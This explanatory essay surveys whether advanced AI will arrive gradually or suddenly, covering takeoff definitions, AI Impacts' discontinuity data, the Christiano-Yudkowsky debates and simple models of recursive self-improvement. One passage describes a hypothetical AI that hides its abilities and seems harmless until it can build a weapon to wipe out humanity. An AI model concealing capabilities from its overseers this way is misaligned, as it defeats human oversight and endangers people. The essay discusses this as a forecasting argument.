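# Will advanced AI arrive gradually or suddenly, and why does everyday AI make it seem near?

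## What do "gradual" and "sudden" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Forecasters disagree about when either will exist. They also disagree about whether it will arrive step by step, through systems only somewhat better than the ones already in use, or in a jump that earlier systems gave little sign of. Regardless of the forecasts, the chatbots people use at work and the films they remember affect how close advanced AI feels. The argument is hard to follow at first, mostly because "gradual" and "sudden" each have several meanings.

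### When it comes, and how fast it goes

A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will exist, so a date means little unless that level is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses "AGI" mainly for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two other milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work. Different wordings of the same milestone can shift the answer by a further ten to fifteen years.

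Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

A forecaster who expects AGI in 2029, after three more years of steady improvement, has a short timeline and expects a gradual arrival. Another who expects little progress until one decisive insight in the 2060s has a long timeline and expects a sudden arrival. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, suspects that short timelines now often go with slow takeoffs. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she argues that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. She adds that people who expect AGI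 within a year or two tend to define it more mildly, so they measure takeoff from a less capable system, which makes it look longer.

When advanced AI arrives may affect how fast takeoff is, but writers disagree about how. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a world in which AI research is not fully automated until the end of 2045. AI would by then have been part of the economy for years, and takeoff would probably be slower than if automation had come early. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents an argument that earlier arrival favors a slower takeoff, because only a handful of laboratories lead the field today and an agreement to go slowly looks easier to reach now than later. Both arguments depend on guesses about the world decades from now, so knowing when someone expects advanced AI tells you rather little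 about how fast a takeoff they should expect.

### A jump up to AGI, or an explosion after it

People have used "hard takeoff" for two different claims, which Ben Garfinkel (2020) named separately in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. "Sudden emergence" is a jump up to AGI. *Sudden emergence*, an entry in the online reference wiki Issawiki, describes a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a leap to extremely capable ones. "Explosive aftermath" concerns what happens once the first highly capable system exists. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes AI then improving extremely rapidly to superintelligence.

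A sudden arrival at human-level AI and a rapid rise beyond it can each happen without the other. A single insight might produce a human-level system with little warning, after which progress stalls because each further gain is far harder than the last. Or AI might improve steadily for a decade, taking over much of the world's office work, and then surpass everyone within a year.

The difference matters for anyone who wants to predict the future of AI from present-day products. If AGI emerges suddenly, people will have had almost no warning from the systems they used beforehand. If it emerges gradually and an intelligence explosion follows, people will have had years of practice with weaker systems, but very little time to adapt to the stronger ones.

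Opinions about the aftermath vary widely. Planned Obsolescence proposes a way to measure it. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year? On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can speed up its own improvement that much only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI runs on. That takes longer, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect a modest boost to research or none, and so no takeoff at all.

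In Bostrom's scheme, "slow" meant taking decades or centuries, but in Cotra's comparison it covers a change that most people would call extremely fast.

### Continuous progress can be very fast

Progress is continuous when it has no large breaks from the earlier trend, but that trend can still be steep. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on its face is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

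A report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy prompted the image. Davidson dates the start of takeoff earlier than Bostrom does. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. He predicted that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Spread evenly, 80 percentage points over 36 months is a little more than 2 points a month. There need not be a sudden jump in any month, yet AI would go from being able to do a fifth of the work to all of it in less time than many university degrees take.

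The writer Raemon objects to the usual vocabulary for this reason in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that needs more calendar time, but people who used the term often meant a smooth one, which may well come sooner. If AI improves smoothly, it can help with AI research throughout (a research feedback loop), whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Raemon proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. They are better words but haven't displaced the old ones, so readers still need to check which sense of "slow takeoff" a writer means.

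### Counting the years in one advance

To say that progress jumped, one needs a way to measure jumps. The research group AI Impacts offers one in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Take some measure of performance and extend its past trend. If a single advance lifts the measure substantially above that line, it is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain:

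size in years = gain from the single advance ÷ average gain per year before it

How large a leap looks depends heavily on how fast progress was before it. Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 2 points a year for a long time, and a new system then gains 20 points at once. That leap equals ten years of progress at the earlier rate (20 ÷ 2). If the score had been rising by 10 points a year, the same leap would equal only two years.

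One real example comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates chess programs by playing them against one another. AI Impacts read its ratings as showing a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), a later and closer study by AI Impacts, dates a four-year discontinuity to 2008. Some of that jump came from faster hardware, because the association moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader. Better software also contributed, since ratings rose sharply on lists that had not changed their hardware. But AI Impacts cites an estimate that the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at that time, which is roughly how much the Swedish jump exceeded the jumps on other lists.

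Even in chess, which has thousands of rated games, the same group found a different year and size for the jump when it looked again, and new equipment affected the result. General intelligence has no measure as tidy as a chess rating, so somebody has to choose one and decide what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts says it uses judgement to decide the trend.

Whether progress counts as sudden can depend on how it is measured. Nuclear weapons were a huge leap in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts also excludes cases where a count goes from zero to one. By that kind of measure, the first scooter of a given brand would represent infinitely many years of progress in a day. If AGI is ever built, the number of AGI systems will also go from zero to one on a particular date, however gradual the progress leading up to it.

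The research feedback loop is hard to classify by this measure. If each advance in AI makes the next one come slightly faster, no single advance has to be far above the trend, so strictly there is no discontinuity. But if growth were fast enough, it would look much like one to people living through it.

### In the laboratory, in the economy or in public view

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects gradual change because weaker systems should already be very useful. He proposed a test based on economic output. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, roughly the growth rate of the most advanced economies, doubling takes 35 years, so even Christiano's slow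 takeoff is far outside anything in living memory.

Daniel Kokotajlo examined whether a takeoff faster than this would be unprecedented in a study for AI Impacts. Using estimates of world output, he checked whether each doubling, in however many years, had followed an earlier one that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC. In one, output doubled in the thousand years up to that date, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. The other falls between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, a period with sparse records. Estimates of prehistoric output are too rough to be strong evidence, but every doubling in the last five thousand years has passed Christiano's test for "slow".

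A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple model in which AI can fully substitute for human work and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output starts just above 1 and rises to roughly 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300, total output goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133, 200 and 400. Output doubles in the last year alone. It also almost exactly doubles over the four years before that, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet the economy grows by less than 3 per cent in the first of those four years and by about 7 per cent in the second. Most people would have perhaps two years of plainly strange figures before the one-year doubling.

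The test also counts AI only once firms use it and output rises, so a laboratory whose systems improved smoothly could still set off a "fast" takeoff if hardly anyone had deployed the weaker versions. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society for much the same reason. In the fast scenario in Planned Obsolescence, AI's cognitive abilities grow rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, while physical technology barely improves at first and then advances sharply. Cotra thinks physical technology is the better guide to how takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies.

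Public attention can jump even when performance improves steadily, as chess again shows. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, the studio of about five hundred seats sold out for all six games and the press covered the match heavily. Yet AI Impacts reports that the Swedish ratings contain no jump of ten years' progress or more between 1984 and 2018. To someone who followed the news rather than the ratings, a fairly steady climb would have looked like a single event.

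### One imagined history

Suppose a laboratory's systems gain 10 points a year on a broad test of cognitive work, in steps of 2 or 3 points, and reach AGI in 2031. The systems then take over the laboratory's research. The steps stay the same size but come monthly, then weekly, and the systems reach superintelligence fourteen months later. Throughout this period, the laboratory sells only an old, weak model. It then releases its best one in a single launch. World output grows by 3 per cent a year up to the launch and doubles in the twelve months after it.

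| Question | In this history | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a jump up to AGI? | Each step is worth about three months of earlier progress | No, the approach is gradual |
| Is there an explosion after AGI? | Superintelligence follows in fourteen months | Yes, the aftermath is sudden |
| Is progress continuous, or merely slow? | No step is larger than before, but the steps come faster and faster | Continuous, and very far from slow |
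| Where does the change happen? | The laboratory sees many small steps; the economy doubles in one year with no four-year doubling before it; the public sees one launch | Gradual in the laboratory, sudden in the economy and in public view |

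## Why do some forecasters expect advanced AI to come step by step?

The laboratory in that imagined history kept its best systems off the market for years. Paul Christiano thinks that would be very expensive. Customers would buy a system almost as good as AGI, and if one laboratory refused to sell, a rival would take the business.

The economist Robin Hanson was already arguing for gradual progress in 2008. His version now looks less relevant, because he expected the first advanced AIs to be human brains copied into computers, and machine learning has moved much faster than brain copying. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the person who took over Hanson's side of the debate. Christiano later defended the essay in a published exchange with Eliezer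 Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden change (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

### Christiano's argument

The case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many well-funded groups will see AGI coming and compete to build it.
2. Before anyone can build a very valuable system, someone can build a slightly worse one.
3. The slightly worse system will be nearly as useful, so its makers will sell it and people will use it.

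Therefore, by the time AGI exists, AI only a little weaker will already have changed the world a great deal.

Large, quick gains are easiest where there is little competition. A big company's team can improve a lot on a game-playing program written by one person, but there is much less room for improvement in an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected that to grow to something more like trillions.

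Money doesn't guarantee that rivals keep up, though. Yudkowsky points to AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He says it stunned specialists because only DeepMind knew how to combine so many pieces. If one laboratory had a lead like that in AGI, the public could see a jump. The laboratory's own staff might still see a series of small steps, so this objection weakens the claim that the public will see AGI arrive gradually more than the claim that progress itself will be gradual.

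Christiano also gives an economic argument that a weaker version will come first. Suppose someone could build an AGI powerful enough to take over the world for some sum of money. Six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have built one that could transform the world for half as much, and made extraordinary profits in those six months. He likewise expects someone to have an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone has one that is great at it.

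Yudkowsky agrees that something weaker always comes first, but thinks it may come only a month or an hour before the stronger system, which is consistent with that premise. Christiano expects a longer interval because he extrapolates from earlier progress. When AI matches people in some field, he thinks it should still be improving at about the same rate as just before. He therefore expects it to take something like a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact.

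The argument depends mostly on the claim that the weaker version is already very useful. Someone who accepts the rest of the argument could still expect a sudden change if they think systems just short of AGI have little use.

Some technologies improve for years before they become useful for a particular task. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, describes how planes overtook ships on the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was some 1,600 miles. Planes kept getting faster while their range was too short for a nonstop crossing, so when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first one in 1919, they flew about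 four times as fast as the best liner.

Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber, however, so planes had been useful for other purposes before 1919. Christiano expects something similar of AI. He thinks designers will make early systems as useful as they can, even if that makes the systems slower or more expensive. He expects the last people a firm removes from a process to have been adding only modestly to its output, so removing them won't cause a leap. In 2021 he predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, which would greatly speed up programming long before AI could do everything.

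The case for gradual arrival assumes that people will use the weaker systems, but firms often adopt new tools slowly. Christiano conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing.

### How often technologies jump

Christiano also thinks few technologies have depended on a single missing ingredient. AI Impacts collected historical evidence on the closely related question of how often progress jumps. It began its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) with candidates from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others. Discover magazine reported that the group offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples.

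For each candidate, the researchers looked for a measure with usable records, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day. They decided whether past progress looked more like a straight line or an exponential curve. They then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier pace each jump represented, and subtracted the years since the previous record. A jump equal to 100 years of earlier progress that came five years after the last record counted as 95 years.

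AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth ten to a hundred years of progress, large if it was worth more, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be well outside any plausible continuation. The last test mattered for cotton gins, because two obscure machines from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but the researchers may not know about the machines in between.

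The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. In all, the researchers counted 88 discontinuities, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from only ten events, since one event can break several trends at once:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
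| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German gun of 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
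| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material loses all electrical resistance | 140 |

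On average, a trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which is roughly a 1 per cent chance of one in any decade. But someone who watched ten unrelated trends for a decade would have close to a 10 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

But Grace also reports that about 14 per cent of the progress in a typical trend came from large, robust jumps. The two figures are so far apart because a jump produces a lot of progress in very little time. The 14 per cent seems more relevant to AGI, because AGI is a level of ability and the question is whether AI will reach that level during a jump or between jumps. On this evidence, the odds favour gradual arrival by about six to one, but sudden arrival is still likely enough to take seriously.

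Progress also tends to be faster after a discontinuity. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace warns that this was a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

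### Whether AI belongs with ships and bombs

AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper limit for technology in general. The bias may be smaller than it sounds, because the researchers examined some trends only over short periods and could have missed jumps outside them. They also found many jumps where they weren't particularly looking. After the work, Grace thought large discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

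The results also depend on which curve the researchers chose. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that pointed to ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. If AI speeds up its own development, its progress may follow a similar curve. Using the same data, one forecaster could then report a series of jumps and another could report none. The shipbuilding curve did not hold, though. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

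Writers can also choose a measure to suit their conclusion. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to people who pick the measure and time window so that even nuclear weapons fit a smooth pattern. The same objection could apply to AI Impacts when it compares explosives by cost, although it also reports the 7,000-year jump.

AI Impacts found discontinuities much more often in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well the product does its main job. The sixteen trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the six in product performance averaged 0.3. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying to improve. Nobody had been working steadily towards bigger ships or higher-flying shells for their own sake. The *Great Eastern* never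 filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired small shells too inaccurately to hit anything smaller than a city, and the Germans seem to have built it mainly to frighten Parisians.

Still, six trends are very few, and demand alone doesn't guarantee smooth progress. People certainly wanted faster messages, and New York held a parade for the first Atlantic cable, which worked for about a month. The telegraph, like the plane, was a new kind of machine competing in a field that ships had led for centuries.

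Nuclear weapons are the comparison most likely to worry a gradualist. Grace lists several things that may explain their jump over earlier explosives. They drew on a newly discovered physical phenomenon. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists realised such a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, below which there is no explosion.

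AI fits some of this poorly. People have discussed AGI for decades, and companies have publicly increased their spending on it. A critical mass is harder to dismiss, because AI that improves itself might also have a threshold below which its improvements die out and above which they multiply. Nobody can tell from the history of ships or explosives whether AI has such a threshold.

AI Impacts examined two trends in AI itself, which are too few to settle much about AI. It found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either chess ratings or image recognition, although the image recognition records before the decisive system, AlexNet, covered only two years.

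### Reasons to think AGI is an exception

Perhaps AGI will arrive suddenly even though most technologies don't. AI Impacts collected the arguments for this and answered each of them.

One argument for sudden progress comes from human evolution. Humans can do far more than other apes despite diverging from them only recently, so a small improvement in brains apparently produced an enormous gain in ability. AI Impacts answers that evolution selected for short-term survival and getting along with others, not for science or engineering, so there was no reason for scientific ability to rise smoothly. AI developers, by contrast, will aim directly at useful abilities. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to better individual brains. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution selected for, a small change to an ape's brain did produce an animal that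 can do physics. This shows that such general designs exist, but engineers could still find many useful, less general ones first.

Others cite brain size as evidence that more computing power might bring disproportionately large gains. AI Impacts says that developers would then already be using as much computing power as they could get, so they would have little left to add at the last moment.

AI Impacts points out that people have discovered many simple ideas, yet large jumps have been rare. Intelligence may depend on one simple idea that nobody has had yet, but to expect a large jump from it, you would need a reason to think that intelligence is simpler than all those other inventions.

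Copying software is easy, which could magnify a jump in AI capability that had already happened but wouldn't create one. A laboratory that built one AGI could soon run a great many copies, especially because training a system usually takes much more computing power than running it. AI Impacts notes that easy copying is normal for software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, and on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

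AI Impacts doubts that AGI will start at a high level on any important measure. A new technology can do so on less important ones. The first plane, for example, was already forty feet wide, because nobody had to build tiny planes first. But people have usually already measured anything important in some broader way. If AGI suddenly transformed the economy, the jump would appear in the long record of how well firms turn resources into profit, and jumps in measures like that are rare.

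The other argument for sudden change is that AI has uneven skills. By the time a driverless car is good enough at everything to be allowed on the road, it may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles, so cycling might suddenly become much safer. AI Impacts answers that such jumps should then happen whenever one kind of thing replaces another, and that new tools usually help people for a while before they replace them.

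Another argument for sudden arrival is that AI could speed up AI research, which would in turn produce better AI. AI Impacts responds that positive feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. It says it would take the argument much more seriously if models of the actual quantities involved pointed to very fast growth. This is the least reassuring of its answers, because people still do the thinking in most familiar feedback loops, while AI would do more and more of it in this one.

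Most of these answers rely on the same observation that large jumps are rare even though simple ideas, copied software and feedback loops are everywhere. If AGI differs from earlier technologies in some important way, several of the answers fail together. AI Impacts also wrote them before it had finished its historical study. At that point it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, and it described the base rate as extremely low. That description is hard to defend given its later finding that large jumps account for about a seventh of progress.

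In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace wrote that she didn't find any of the arguments for a jump very compelling. But she thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden takeoff a substantial probability.

### Small steps in quick succession

In 2025 Google DeepMind adopted a limited form of gradualism in its plans for making AGI safe. It assumes "approximate continuity," meaning that AI's general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. It does not predict how much calendar time this progress will take.

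Suppose a laboratory's best system gains one point on a broad test each time the laboratory doubles its inputs. If inputs double once a year, gaining ten points takes ten years. If AI takes over the research and inputs double every month, it takes ten months. Approximate continuity holds in both cases because each doubling still adds one point, but it would fail if a single doubling added all ten.

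Christiano has described a similar acceleration. At some point AI doubles the pace of the whole field of AI research. Perhaps six months later it doubles the pace again, then again after another three months, and so on. If each interval is half as long as the one before, four of these doublings take just over eleven months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 11.25) and make research sixteen times as fast. The total would never reach twelve months however many more doublings followed, although physical limits would surely end the process first.

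It isn't obvious how to check that progress was continuous in this sense. When Christiano suggested measuring the speed of AI research, Yudkowsky asked what would go on the vertical axis. Christiano proposed tracking how much computing power a chosen task takes. One could also hold the resources fixed and track the quality of the results, or even the revenue they bring in. Each is measurable, but Yudkowsky doubted that people would learn much about what matters from the fall in computing power.

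Roughly continuous progress helps a laboratory because tests on one system remain a reasonable guide to the next, provided the next uses only somewhat more computing power and research. Engineers can find a fault in a weaker system and correct it before they build a stronger one. They have about a year to do so if inputs double every year, but only about four weeks if inputs double every month.

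## Why do others expect a sudden change?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that people may get less than four weeks. He argued this in two long debates, first with Robin Hanson and then with Paul Christiano.

### The debates of 2008 and 2021

In the first debate, according to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to change the world much as the Industrial Revolution had. Mechanical gears led to steam engines, which led to railways. After a few decades the world was very different, but nobody could name the day it industrialised.

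Yudkowsky expected AI to advance far faster. He thought that once researchers had built something like a human mind, they would give it more computing power, it would add new abilities of its own, and it would soon become superintelligent. He expected this to take between a few hours and a few years, not decades, depending on when one starts counting.

By 2021 the two sides were closer than their labels suggest. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but he gave a fast one about a one in three chance. A slow takeoff would give people time to notice and prepare. In a fast one, transformative AI might arrive while most people still believed it was thirty years away.

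Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give much warning even if AI improved steadily. Governments can take years to approve driverless cars, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone's approval. He has seriously said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. He also thinks a dangerous AI might hide its abilities. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could wipe out humanity. Its best plan is to seem harmless for the year it takes to reach 800.

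The point about regulation is plausible, but it concerns what the public sees rather than how AI improves. The point about hiding is harder to use in a forecast, because a lack of visible economic effects would be equally consistent with AI concealing its abilities and with AI not having them.

Yudkowsky also expects AI's abilities themselves to jump, and this is where he and Christiano disagree most.

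### A threshold where abilities combine

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is human evolution. Chimps have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans roughly four times as many as chimps, but only the second increase led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Similarly, developers might enlarge their AI systems many times with ordinary results, then get something completely different from the next increase.

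A sudden change could happen if some abilities are of little use separately but very useful together. An AI that can design an experiment and write the code for it, but can't tell when the result is wrong, still needs a person to check its work. If it could also recognize wrong results, it could work alone.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates how steady progress can seem sudden with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Someone reports modest progress in a third-tier journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, but all of society changes the year it goes from 66 to 200, even though the rate of progress is the same. People would see a smooth trend if they had the right scale, but they may only identify that scale afterwards.

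Christiano, like AI Impacts, replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When the boss finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies have strong reasons to look for such omissions, so they should usually find each one before much unused ability builds up.

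Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when developers are trying to build general systems. He pointed to AI systems of the time, such as GPT-3, which handled a wide range of tasks shallowly. But he saw no strong reason to expect a system with almost all of human depth, most of human breadth and a tenth of the practical effect to come before a fully general one.

The change from apes to people took about seven million years and passed through many intermediate species. *Homo erectus*, for example, probably had language but not mathematics. But seven million years is only 1.4 per cent of the 500 million since complex animals appeared, and 1.4 per cent of the history of AI is about one year. Astral Codex Ten makes this comparison and rightly calls it forced, because there is no reason to expect evolution and engineering to proceed at the same relative pace. The example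 of the apes shows that a threshold is possible for minds in general, but it is little help in estimating how likely one is for AI.

### A missing insight

Progress could also jump because someone has an idea that everyone else has missed. Yudkowsky says the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first plane that could fly at all, not by taking one that couldn't and making its wings four times as long. He adds that a year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that used 95 per cent of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. On this view, transformative AI will come from a discovery about how to make machines truly intelligent, and enlarging current systems won't be enough.

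Such an insight could have a large effect very quickly because the computers needed to use it would already exist. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run ten AI systems that can each do a human researcher's work. If someone then finds a method that needs only a hundredth of the computing power, the laboratory can run a thousand such systems that same week without buying more chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, an insight that cut the computing power needed a hundredfold would equal a little over four years of progress. To equal the ten years that AI Impacts used as its cut-off, an insight would have to make software about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as efficient. Software already improves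 so fast that even a hugely important idea might not meet that cut-off. But the staff of a laboratory that went from ten artificial researchers to a thousand in a week would surely find the change sudden.

In 2021 Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's picture leaves too little room for valuable ideas that most people have overlooked. Christiano's reply again relies on competition. Few fields now offer bigger rewards than AI, so his argument seems stronger today than it would have been when a handful of academics worked on it.

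The history of AI software also gives his view some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an average of a factor of about 2.5 a year, and they describe the historical pace as smooth and steady.

They also cite evidence that many software improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, an idea may be of little use until a laboratory has more chips, which makes it less likely that anyone could get vastly more out of existing chips. But researchers have had more chips almost every year, so they may never have looked very hard for ideas that suit a fixed supply.

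### How the research feedback loop works

If AI speeds up its own improvement, progress could become extremely fast even without a threshold to cross or a missing insight to find. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in less than 21 hours they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing. He doubts that they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. The old pace of improvement reflected how much thought people were putting into chips, so far more thought should speed it up.

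But ideas also tend to get harder to find. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, and a small model shows how. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips. Suppose that

A = (all the research done so far)^r

where r measures how well research pays off. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed set of chips.

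1. To double A, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
2. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research each month.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, which is the same as 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 2, each doubling needs about 1.41 times as much research as the last and the AI works twice as fast, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

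| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time until software is 16 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | About 31 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months | About 79 months |

When r is 2, the endless series of doublings takes only about 41 months in total (12 ÷ 0.293). Software can't become infinitely good, so some part of the model must fail before then. The first sixteenfold improvement takes 31 months and the next takes less than eight, though there is no jump in any single week.

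When r is 0.7, progress slows down even though AI does all of its own research, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion if ideas get harder to find at a fast enough rate.

Nobody knows r very well. It should roughly equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which makes r about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down. They also list other estimates of how fast software improves at the largest scales, from 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training to 10 times a year for the whole process. If research effort triples each year, the low figure gives an r of about 0.8 and the high one gives about 2.1, so the published estimates are consistent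 with progress either slowing down or speeding up.

This border resembles the critical mass of a nuclear bomb. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how much AI adds to research with how quickly further research gets harder. Growth starts to amplify itself when AI's contribution outweighs the added difficulty, and the paper argues that this needn't happen at any particular level of intelligence. Two laboratories with equally capable AI could then be on opposite sides of the border, perhaps because one has more chips for experiments.

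### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Suppose instead that a project has ten stages of equal length and AI completes some of them instantly. The project goes twice as fast if AI handles five stages and ten times as fast if it handles nine, but it can't go any faster than that unless the tenth stage speeds up too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already run into such a limit because people there can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

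The same arithmetic complicates Christiano's view that the last people replaced in a process will have been adding only modestly to its output. In this example, only the person doing the tenth stage is holding the project back, so replacing them could produce a leap. But by then research would already be going ten times as fast as before, and outsiders might well notice that.

The need for experiments is another limit. An AI can suggest a thousand changes to a training method in an afternoon, but someone has to train models to find out which changes work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments matter that much, a large new workforce of AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. It is unclear how far clever researchers can make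 up for a shortage of experiments, and a study that tried to measure this from changes in prices was inconclusive.

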